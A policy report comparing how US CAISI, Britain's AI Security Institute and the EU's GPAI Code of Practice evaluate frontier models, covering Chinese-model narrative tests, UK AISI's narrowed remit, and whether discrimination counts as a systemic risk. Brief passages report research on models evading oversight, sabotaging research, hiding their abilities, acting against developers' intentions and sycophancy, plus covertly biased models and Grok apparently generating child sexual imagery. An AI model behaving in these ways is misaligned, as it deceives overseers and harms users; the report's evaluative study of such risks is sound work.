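| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capabilities |

On 13 August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick, citing press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing information on content manipulation in its evaluations of Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He called this a "critical gap", pointed to the Action Plan's instruction, and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and disinformation. He wanted an answer by 1 September. CAISI's next assessment of a Chinese model, published on 17 September, covered GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities.

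The evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 support Khanna's point, as neither includes a narrative test. But they don't show whether CAISI stopped testing or only stopped publishing the results. The phrase "as appropriate" in the Action Plan lets CAISI keep results private. IFP's 2026 study still listed Communist Party propaganda among CAISI's core evaluations, along with weapons and cyber risks.

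Limited staff and money may be part of the explanation. Mythos Preview made cyberattacks a much more urgent problem in spring 2026, and a small centre could reasonably have moved people to work on them. Political interference is another possibility. Khanna cited reports that others in government had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its model assessments, and he asked Lutnick to justify this.

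### How the test differs from the EU's concern with manipulation

In CAISI's published work on Chinese models, the narrative test comes closest to the EU's category of harmful manipulation, but the two have little in common. CAISI tests whether a Chinese model repeats one government's claims when someone raises a sensitive subject, while the Code's category covers any model that enables strategic manipulation, regardless of who built it or who benefits.

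A campaign consultant could use an American model to write thousands of false messages, each adapted to the fears of a particular Polish voter. The Code is plainly meant to address this kind of danger. CAISI's test would not detect it, because it doesn't measure whether a model will help with such a campaign or whether the messages change anyone's mind. A model with a perfect score on party narratives could still write highly effective propaganda for someone other than the party.

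A Chinese model that gives a student the Communist Party's account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings would do badly on CAISI's test. Under the Code, that answer looks more like a risk to freedom of information, which signatories assess only if they identify it as systemic. It could become harmful manipulation if a developer deliberately used a popular model to shift opinion across a large population.

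CAISI's method would be easy to adapt. A European evaluator could replace the talking points with claims that the Russian government promotes, translate the questions into Polish or Romanian, and run the test on models from any country. CAISI already ran the test on American models for comparison, so the restriction to Chinese models is a policy choice. The evaluator would still have to decide which claims are false and defend those decisions in public.

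### New directors and another new name

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. According to Khanna's letter, the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, in April, four days after he started. Many people attributed this to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna's letter calls this a resignation but also cites reports that the White House forced Fall out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director.

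CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September, so the turnover didn't stop its work. The reports of blocked publications are more troubling for anyone who relies on its results. If officials can hold back an assessment, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI has found nothing, hasn't looked, or has found something it may not publish.

The latest name change came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* said the new term better captures the technology's promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

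The mandate hardly changed. NIST lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, but it replaces "AI" with "SI" and refers generally to NIST staff where Lutnick had named the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. The centre still has to focus on demonstrable risks and oppose burdensome foreign regulation. It must also still look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, so it could publish tests for party narratives again without new instructions.

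## Whether Britain's renamed AI Security Institute narrowed its work

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, four months before the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. People disagreed at once about whether anything else was changing. The evidence supports the claim that ministers narrowed UK AISI's stated remit, but mostly contradicts the claim that the institute narrowed its research. Too little is public to settle whether it narrowed the tests it runs on models before their release.

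### The announcement

The new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Its examples of such risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. UK AISI would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

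In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described UK AISI's staff as scientists who were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He said they were not politicians and should not be. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and said Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

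Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, saying that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. These included its work on AI assurance, which aims to make sure that organisations adopt AI safely, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

Kyle didn't limit the institute to studying criminals and hostile states. He told Onwurah that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore those risks. In Munich he had said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic".

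### The case that the institute narrowed

The institute's 2023 remit was much wider. Rishi Sunak's government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made societal impacts one of four priorities for early evaluations. Under that heading it listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects, manipulation, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions. Most of these are also among the EU's examples of possible systemic risks.

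People close to the project took the bias part of its remit seriously. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the 2023 AI Safety Summit, told MPs in evidence published by Parliament that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk.

Critics also pointed out that Kyle spoke in the same week as the Paris AI Action Summit, where Britain and the United States both refused to sign the final declaration. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, suggested that Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called the change a "sharp turn" towards American priorities. The British government said it did not sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

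The timing is suggestive, but Kyle didn't simply copy the American position. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, whereas Kyle spent part of his speech on loss of control. That speech and the letter to Onwurah show that Meyer was wrong to write that the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI "running amok". Meyer first published his article before Kyle spoke.

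The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

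The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different objection. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, worried that the AI Security Institute, working with the defence ministry and AI companies, would examine military uses of AI only superficially and approve systems before they were ready. She didn't mention bias. Her criticism was about the quality and independence of security testing, and it would apply even if the British institute tested for every risk on the EU's list.

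### The case that only the name changed

Kyle said in the announcement that the "work of the AI Security Institute won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

Kyle's wording varied, however. He wrote in the statement that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" bias, and in his letter to Onwurah the same day that it "will not focus" on bias. The first suggests that nothing had changed, while the second sounds like a decision.

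At least one outside critic agreed that the institute's work was already narrow before the name change. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation accused the government of "doubling down" on narrow risks. The center wanted the institute to promote good uses of AI instead.

The institute's earlier publications give Hogarth some support. Its 2023 founding paper said safety and security were in scope. In October 2024, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the institute chose its subjects by looking for critical risks "with the greatest potential for harm". Its societal impacts team had also begun to consider criminal misuse. Donald Trump had not yet won the presidential election, so the institute's interest in crime, at least, did not begin as a concession to his administration.

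In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director later wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name" (Beaumont, 2025). This makes it hard to defend the claim that nothing changed.

### The stated remit

The institute's stated scope narrowed on bias. In 2023 the government listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would test for, but in 2025 it said the institute would not focus on bias. Freedom of speech was never among the evaluation priorities in the founding paper, so Kyle's decision to rule it out looks more like a political signal than a change of plan.

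The institute had done some work on bias. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described two studies as examples of its early work for the 2023 summit. In one, researchers repeated an earlier academic test of image generators on a newer and wider range of models. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. Some models given the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

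The other study tested career advice. Researchers invented teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When one teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, 93% of the model's recommendations were for diplomacy and only 4% were for work as a historian. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose careers because biased advice could affect how much a person earns.

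This was a well-designed test of discrimination that the institute could have run on every new model, but there is no public sign that it did. In the same document, the institute said it would build on the bias work with studies of realistic users, concentrating on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. By October 2024, its list of testing priorities included manipulation and unsafe advice but no longer mentioned bias.

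The institute had therefore moved away from bias at least four months before its name changed, and the move began under Sunak's government. Kyle's decision to turn this gradual shift into a policy still mattered. In 2024 the institute said it was surveying risks outside its initial agenda and would build the capacity to work on them, so its researchers could have proposed more bias tests. After February 2025, proposing them would have meant contradicting a minister's public statement.

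Later ministers kept to Kyle's position. In November 2025 Narayan, the AI minister, gave an MP an answer on bias that did not mention UK AISI in its main points. He relied instead on existing equality and data protection law, regulators, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which he described in the past tense (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Two months later another MP asked what the government had done to assess AI's impact on society. Narayan replied that UK AISI's role was to build evidence on risks so that the government could understand their "security implications" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

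There is a reasonable argument for leaving discrimination to regulators. Narayan told a parliamentary committee on human rights that British equality law applies to an employer that uses a biased tool, whether the tool is a frontier model or a simple statistical formula. He added that UK AISI complements the regulators by understanding models in greater depth, according to a transcript from the UK Parliament. Since the career study, though, UK AISI has published little on discrimination that a regulator could use, so regulators have to find out for themselves whether a new model favours the children of rich parents.

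Kyle's assurance that his department would handle bias is also outdated, because the government broke up the department in July 2026. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and responsibility for misinformation and online safety went to the culture department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* doesn't mention AI assurance or the Fairness Innovation Challenge, although some of that work may have moved to the Cabinet Office with AI strategy.

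The AI Security Institute says its formal mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is still easily broad enough to include discrimination. The restriction comes from ministers' statements, so a future minister could lift it without rewriting the mission.

### The published research

The AI Security Institute listed 97 blog posts from February 2024 to October 2026. It published 25 in the year or so before the renaming and 72 in the 20 months after it. Sorting each post by its title and summary gives these totals:

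| Main subject | Before (5 February 2024 to 10 February 2025) | After (11 March 2025 to 26 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack and defence | 1 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Autonomy, alignment and control | 2 | 18 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 6 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Crime, fraud and child sexual abuse material | 0 | 3 |
| General tests of leading models | 3 | 0 |
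| Evaluation methods and tools | 8 | 13 |
| Partnerships, the institute itself and other | 8 | 13 |
| **Total** | **25** | **72** |

The largest increase was in autonomy, alignment (making models behave as people intend) and control. The institute published 18 posts on whether models evade oversight, sabotage research or hide their abilities, which suggests that it was not concerned only with criminals and hackers.

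Posts about people and society also became more common, rising from two early posts to eight later ones. The early posts were a survey on whether AI should behave like a human and a call for grant applications on "systemic AI safety". The later posts include studies of persuasion, chatbots as a source of information for voters, and whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. Others cover productivity at work, how people use AI agents, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

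The count has several weaknesses:

- There are so few early posts that one or two could change the picture. Posts on people and society rose from 8% to 11% of the total, but they fell from 22% to 17% if posts on methods, partnerships and the institute itself are left out.
- A post announcing a partnership counts as much as one about a study with 76,000 participants.
- Many posts fit more than one subject. The institute filed its main post on crime under "Societal Resilience", as its own AI Security Institute listing shows, so its labels would give different totals.
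- Titles can hide important work. The two bias studies appeared under "Our approach to evaluations", which the table counts as a post about methods.
- Blog posts leave out whatever the institute tells only governments and developers.

Studies are also published some time after the research begins, so the persuasion study, which came out in December 2025, may have begun before the renaming. This is less likely for the sycophancy and AI-identity studies, which came out in April and June 2026.

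The institute's plans are consistent with its blog. *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It describes societal resilience as "a new research activity for 2025". Three months after ministers spoke of a tighter focus on security, the institute was starting a team to study what happens when ordinary people and businesses come to depend on AI.

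That team chose four priorities, according to the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*: overreliance on AI in critical services such as energy grids, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. It also wanted to monitor AI's effects on jobs, education, healthcare, justice and the spread of information. It justified this work partly by citing chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm. The Code of Practice also mentions public mental health, so part of UK AISI's newest work overlaps with the EU's concerns and goes well beyond weapons.

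The institute's leadership shows some continuity. According to a progress report from the AI Safety Institute, it hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, in early 2024 to lead its work on societal impacts. He was still a research director at the renamed AI Security Institute in late 2026, when it continued to list human influence and societal resilience among its research areas. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also covered societal impacts, including people's growing use of AI to research political issues.

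None of the 72 later posts is mainly about discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression, and none of the six areas in the research agenda is about them. The closest the later posts come to privacy is a July 2025 international exercise that tested, among other things, whether AI agents leak sensitive information.

In its earlier study, the institute checked whether AI gave different career advice to boys and girls or to rich and poor families. In its 2025 agenda, it planned to test whether people who ask AI for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off, but didn't propose to check for those differences. The institute still studies how AI affects people, but pays much less attention to whether AI treats some groups worse than others.

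The claim that research narrowed is therefore mostly wrong. UK AISI studied more subjects after the renaming than before, and the main work it dropped, testing for bias, had disappeared from its published priorities before the change.

### Crime, fraud and child sexual abuse material

The criminal misuse team accounts for some of the growth. In July 2025, five months after Kyle announced the team, the institute was still advertising for someone to lead its work.

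The institute's early tests measured how readily models help with crime. With government partners, it wrote questions asking for technical help, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. Some were openly criminal, and others could have had an innocent purpose. Researchers reworded the questions to make a larger set and put them to a range of models. A language model then graded each response as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. A high share of substantial answers suggested that a model's developer had not trained it well enough to refuse.

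The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text, allowed only one question at a time, and measured whether a model complied, not whether its answer would help a criminal succeed. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 had the same weakness. In early 2026 the institute published a new method for measuring how much text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which should be a better measure of actual danger.

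Voice and image generation may be a bigger problem than text. In Munich, Kyle described criminals who had stolen $25 million by using live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* set out plans to test models that produce audio, video and images, and to examine the consumer apps built on them. The team also analyses anonymised AI usage records for signs of criminal use and attempts to get around safeguards.

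Work on child sexual abuse material began more slowly. Kyle had mentioned it prominently, noting that the Internet Watch Foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse images had quadrupled in a year. The research agenda three months later described it only as "one emerging area we are exploring". The institute published its approach in December 2025, describing how it works with the government and outside experts to prevent people from making and spreading such images.

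In this respect the renaming brought UK AISI closer to the EU. The Code of Practice includes such material among its examples, but the institute's founding paper did not list it as an evaluation priority.

### Tests before release

Pre-deployment tests matter most to a regulator because they can reveal a danger before the public has access to a model. They are also the hardest part of UK AISI's work to compare over time. The institute publishes only some of its results, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for the tests.

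In February 2024 the institute said that its pre-deployment testing would cover misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. That May it published its first technical results, which covered chemistry, biology, cyber, agents and safeguards, but not societal impacts. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024) says that the institute had also built sets of tests for "the impacts on society" and had evaluated 16 models. It doesn't say which models the institute ran those tests on, or whether any of those models were unreleased at the time.

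The 2025 research agenda describes pre-deployment tests for cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomy and safeguards, but it describes the human influence work as laboratory studies and public surveys, and the societal resilience work as monitoring how people use AI. The institute may have dropped societal tests from its pre-deployment work while adding tests for criminal misuse, or societal tests may never have been a regular part of that work.

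Time constraints may explain this better than politics. The institute wrote in 2024 that its automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while its most thorough tests could take several weeks. Studies with human participants are among the slower tests. Researchers can send thousands of criminal requests to an unreleased model in an afternoon, but to test whether it changes people's minds, they have to recruit people and let them talk to it. Developers rarely want to delay a release for such studies.

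The results the institute has published since the renaming are mainly about security and control. Its 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 were about cyber capabilities. In November 2025, it reported on whether several Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5, would act against their developers' intentions. It has not published a pre-deployment report on discrimination or persuasion.

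This doesn't prove that the institute narrowed its pre-deployment testing, since it had published no such report before the renaming either. But for the EU, the lack of persuasion results is arguably a bigger problem than the lack of work on bias. Signatories of the Code must always assess harmful manipulation, and UK AISI studies the subject in depth. If the institute tests persuasion only in separate research projects, European officials could learn a lot about how AI changes people's minds and still not know whether a forthcoming model is more persuasive than the last one.

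## The case for testing effects on fundamental rights, and the case against

European policymakers also argued about bias while independent experts were drafting the Code of Practice in 2024 and 2025. The experts who chaired the drafting accepted that discrimination by AI was serious. People disagreed about whether the developer of a frontier model should have to test for it, or the companies that build products on the model.

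### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination was originally on the main list of systemic risks. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* names six types in the November 2024 draft: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

Accounts differ on when it lost that place. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, trace the change to the second draft, which separated "systemic risks" from "additional risks for consideration". The Commission published that draft on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). But Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, place it in the third draft, in March 2025. Two of these three took part in the drafting,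 and the third draft's notes fit their account better. According to the notes, the chairs had "sharpened" the list since the second draft, and other laws were a better way to deal with some risks they had considered for it.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made only the four risks on today's list compulsory. Discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material had become risks "for potential consideration".

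The chairs' two main reasons were that they wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that they thought the rest of the AI Act, data protection law and the EU's laws on digital platforms and markets could handle the others. They added that providers could still choose to assess more risks, so the Code would not limit assessments to too few.

Critics objected within days. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, a digital rights group, told Euronews that the draft "confirms what many of us had feared". CAIDP, an AI policy group that belonged to three of the four working groups, also complained that the draft made rights risks optional.

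On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the Commission. They included Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the European Parliament; Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states under Spain's presidency; and current and former members of parliament from the centre-right to the Greens. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025) said that making rights assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the final deal on the Act. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the change.

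On the other side, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) recall in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that large American technology companies and people worried about existential risk both pushed for the Code to concentrate on extreme dangers. These two groups often disagree about other questions of regulation.

The final text of July 2025 made concessions to both sides. It dropped the phrase "potential consideration" and requires signatories to draw on the examples of rights risks when they compile their lists. The chairs also added a new source of risk, capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights. These changes would make it harder for a provider to overlook discrimination. But the chairs did not return discrimination to the compulsory list, and they made being specific to advanced capabilities an essential characteristic of any systemic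 risk. The third draft's appendix had listed it as one of six considerations. A provider could therefore still decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

As co-chair of the Parliament's working group on the Act, Benifei welcomed the Code as a balance between industry and civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that he also joined other members in complaining about weaker risk assessment and last-minute cuts to public transparency. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* called the final text a significant step for fundamental rights but criticised the "closed-doors process" with industry.

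Torchio and Goodger praised the final Code for no longer ranking systemic risks, but Appendix 1.4 still ranks them in practice by listing four. They also want the AI Office to add discrimination when it reviews the Code.

### The case for compulsory testing

The negotiators argued that, under the Act, deciding which models carry extra duties is legally separate from deciding which risks their providers must assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether it carries those duties. In their view, the Code wrongly used capabilities to select the risks as well, and so excluded harms that the Act names. They also cited case law of the EU's top court that only the legislature can settle the essential rules of a subject, which would mean that a voluntary code cannot narrow them.

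The negotiators' agreement across party lines is good evidence of what Parliament thought it had won. It doesn't settle what the law means, because they also agreed to a definition containing the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites other parts of the Act to support testing for effects on fundamental rights. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It would be strange to require them to report such a breach after release but not to look for the risk beforehand. The Commission may also write its own rules if technical standards don't address fundamental rights well enough.

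The history of Recital 110 also supports this side. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say that legislators took it almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. That code covers bias and privacy. Caroli, one of the coauthors, worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser, so she was in a position to know where the recital came from.

Another argument for testing is practical and doesn't depend on how anyone reads the definition. Only the developer can examine some of the causes of discrimination. A recruitment company that licenses a model, for example, usually can't inspect the data it was trained on. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cite LAION-5B, an AI training set of images in which outside researchers found child sexual abuse material. They could find it only because the dataset was open, and most are not. CDT adds that the third draft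 required developers to document how they looked for bias in their data, but not to share this with the companies building on their models.

Voluntary assessment also weakens outside checks. Under the third draft, external evaluators had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter published by CDT, groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's charity 5Rights objected that providers would be selecting risks instead of investigating them. A company that rules out discrimination early avoids the extra work before release that finding it would create.

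### The case for leaving discrimination to other laws

Whether a biased model harms anyone depends heavily on how people use it, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. A model that slightly prefers some surnames does much more damage when it screens job applicants than when it writes poems. Even in hiring, the employer chooses the criteria, how many people to interview and whether a human checks the ranking. The developer controls none of these choices and can't test every possible use.

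Hacker and colleagues also acknowledge that a wide list of risks would create more uncertainty for providers, and possibly costs they could neither calculate nor reduce. They expect the Commission to address bias at first through the companies that use high-risk systems, and to focus on more extreme dangers when it supervises model developers.

The chairs are partly right that other laws apply. The table lists what each law offers and the gaps CDT found in March 2025.

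| Law | What it offers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's rules on high-risk systems | Risk management and checks for bias in data, for uses such as recruitment | Many products built on a model are not high-risk, and a product's maker may be unable to fix a flaw in the model |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data, and impact assessments | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model |
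| Digital Services Act | Assessment of risks to fundamental rights by very large platforms and search engines | Covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Duties for the largest "gatekeeper" companies | Requires no assessment of fundamental rights, and some model developers are not gatekeepers |

The law will look fairly strong on paper for recruitment once the postponed high-risk rules apply. It is weaker for informal uses. For example, a teenager's conversation with a chatbot about careers may well fall outside those rules.

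A legal duty to assess risks to fundamental rights doesn't guarantee a useful assessment. The Digital Services Act already imposes this duty on large platforms, but CDT cites an early analysis which found that platforms focused on what users post and neglected the design of their own services.

### A hiring model under the Code's three conditions

Suppose hundreds of recruitment products use the same frontier model to rank applicants, and the model places people with Turkish or Roma names below equally qualified people with German names. This risk counts as systemic only if it affects the market, spreads at scale and is specifically linked to high-impact capabilities.

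The market condition is the easiest to meet. Unequal access to work affects the labour market directly, and the Act counts negative effects on fundamental rights towards market impact. People could still misread the phrase and look only for economic damage. A later version of *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* therefore recommends guidance stating that market impact includes effects on rights, and proposes that legislators eventually delete the phrase.

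The model could also spread the harm by giving many employers the same prejudice, so that an applicant can't escape it by applying elsewhere. If ten employers with different prejudices each have a one-in-five chance of unfairly rejecting her, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one model that has the same one-in-five chance of unfairly rejecting her and ranks her the same way each time, the chance is one in five.

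Hacker and colleagues regard this kind of collective harm, which is greater than the sum of the individual harms, as a mark of systemic risk. They also consider the scale of the damage, whether it is reversible and whether it can cascade. Hiring discrimination meets the scale criterion. Its harm is less clearly irreversible, since an employer can switch to another model, though switching does little for someone who has already spent two years out of work.

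That leaves the third condition, and it decides the case.

### What "specific to" means

If a risk counts only when frontier models alone can cause it, hiring discrimination does not count. Hacker and colleagues point out that machine-learning systems have been discriminating since the 2010s.

But this reading excludes too much, because it would also rule out cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code's description of cyber offence, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" and significantly increasing the potential impact of attacks. Both phrases can apply to attacks that were already possible. The drafters seem to have accepted that a risk can be specific to advanced capabilities if those capabilities make it much worse.

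On that reading, a provider has to ask whether its new model makes discrimination worse, and can't dismiss the risk just by showing that older models were biased too. CDT argues that greater capability can make it worse, citing 2024 research that found larger models could be more biased against speakers of African American English, even though they processed the dialect better. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute, because it links discrimination to increasing capability. But the models in that research are now several generations old, and a finding about one American dialect may not hold for European minorities.

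CDT also argues that a model's reach should be enough to make a risk systemic, since the Act says systemic risks increase with reach as well as capability. The wording of Article 3(65) is against this, because reach is one way to show an impact on the market, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

The Commission's power to designate a model partly for its number of users gives some support to the argument from reach. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, which its developer said fell below the computing threshold but which the Commission could have designated this way. If only dangers from the most advanced capabilities counted as systemic risks, the provider of a model designated for its reach might have none to assess, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

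Scholars who favour a wide scope have also found the question difficult. In September 2025, Hacker and colleagues wrote that large-scale discrimination "may not fall under current legal definitions". They suggested that poor drafting might be to blame and doubted that anything short of amending the Act would fix it. In a later version of the paper, they conclude that large-scale discrimination does count as a systemic risk, but express doubts about the evidence. They still recommend that legislators stop tying systemic risk to the most advanced models.

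The looser reading fits the Code better, because the strict one would undermine the Code's own list. The looser reading doesn't automatically make discrimination a systemic risk, but it changes the issue from a legal argument to a question that providers could investigate by testing.

### What tests of discrimination can show

In the basic test for discrimination, researchers give a model two applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership, repeat this many times, and compare the results. Britain's institute used much the same method in its study of career advice. For one fictional teenager, changing whether the parents were richer or poorer made a difference too large to attribute to chance.

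Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because their effect depends on the employer's cut-off score. Suppose a model gives one group of applicants an average score of 70 and an equally qualified group 69, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows the effect at two cut-offs.

| Employer's cut-off | First group interviewed | Second group interviewed | Second group's disadvantage |
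|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the first group passes | 50% | 42% | 16% lower chance |
| The top 5% of the first group passes | 5% | 3.3% | 35% lower chance |

Both rows describe the same model, but two tests of it can give different results without either being wrong. An evaluator who reports the average score would find a difference of one point in 70 and might call the model fair, while one who simulates a competitive vacancy would find serious discrimination.

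Tests can also give different results because models avoid stating stereotypes but still act on them. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say that advanced models still discriminate "but do so covertly". Hacker and colleagues' later version cites a 2025 paper by Bai and others whose title makes a similar point, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. A test that asks a model whether women make good engineers may find no bias, even when a test that has it rank engineers' CVs finds a clear preference for men.

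The civil society groups' open letter cites a list of hazards from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that developers can identify such risks in practice. The list shows that people can name the hazards, but not that they can measure them consistently.

Disagreement between tests is a good reason not to set a single pass mark for "bias", but a weaker reason not to test at all. A provider could choose a common use such as recruitment, test pairs of applications at several cut-offs, and run the same test on its previous model. If the new model discriminated more, or in ways that were harder to detect, that would be evidence that greater capability had increased the risk. If it discriminated less, the provider would have a much better reason for leaving discrimination off its list than the fact that older models were biased too.

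### How developers treat rights risks

Before the Code was finished, developers' own safety frameworks included little about rights. The chairs had cited these frameworks in support of the third draft. The open letter listed nine, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and said that all but one made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. It also said that Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias and discrimination. ALLAI, which took part in the drafting, likewise found in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that emerging practice in AI safety often leaves out fundamental rights.

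These groups were campaigning for a wider Code, and a company can test for bias without including it in a framework for extreme risks. Their criticism also predates the final text, so it doesn't show whether any signatory has since identified a risk to fundamental rights as systemic.

An example came in January 2026, when the BBC reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, appeared to have made child sexual imagery. xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter, but such material isn't among the four risks that signatories must always assess. It is unclear from the incident alone whether xAI assessed the risk and judged it acceptable, or never identified it as systemic.

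The AI Office is better placed to find out. Signatories must give it their full frameworks and a report on each model, while the public can expect only summaries, according to Torchio and Goodger. The Office could compare the reports and publish how many signatories identified discrimination, privacy or abuse imagery as systemic risks, without naming companies or revealing trade secrets.

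## How far weapons, cyber and autonomy tests match the EU's categories

British and American evaluators concentrate on dangers close to three of the Code's four specified risks: CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. European regulators should find the evaluators' work most useful in these areas. The match is closest for cyber offence. Published CBRN tests cover only chemistry and biology, and most of the published evidence on loss of control comes from Britain.

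### Chemistry and biology

The simplest tests measure knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on chemistry and one on biology, and had people with doctorates or similar experience answer them. These experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60% higher than the experts' in relative terms, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which implies a score of roughly 61%.

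A model that knows a lot of biology may still be a poor guide in a laboratory. The institute therefore asks models to write step-by-step protocols for experiments. A language model marks each protocol out of ten against a rubric, and a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential and wouldn't work. Researchers checked the rubric by trying some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

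The institute also asks models to work out why an experiment went wrong. Human experts scored 44% on these biology questions, and the best models did almost 90% better. However, models still couldn't design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. All these results are for models released by October 2025, and current models are probably better.

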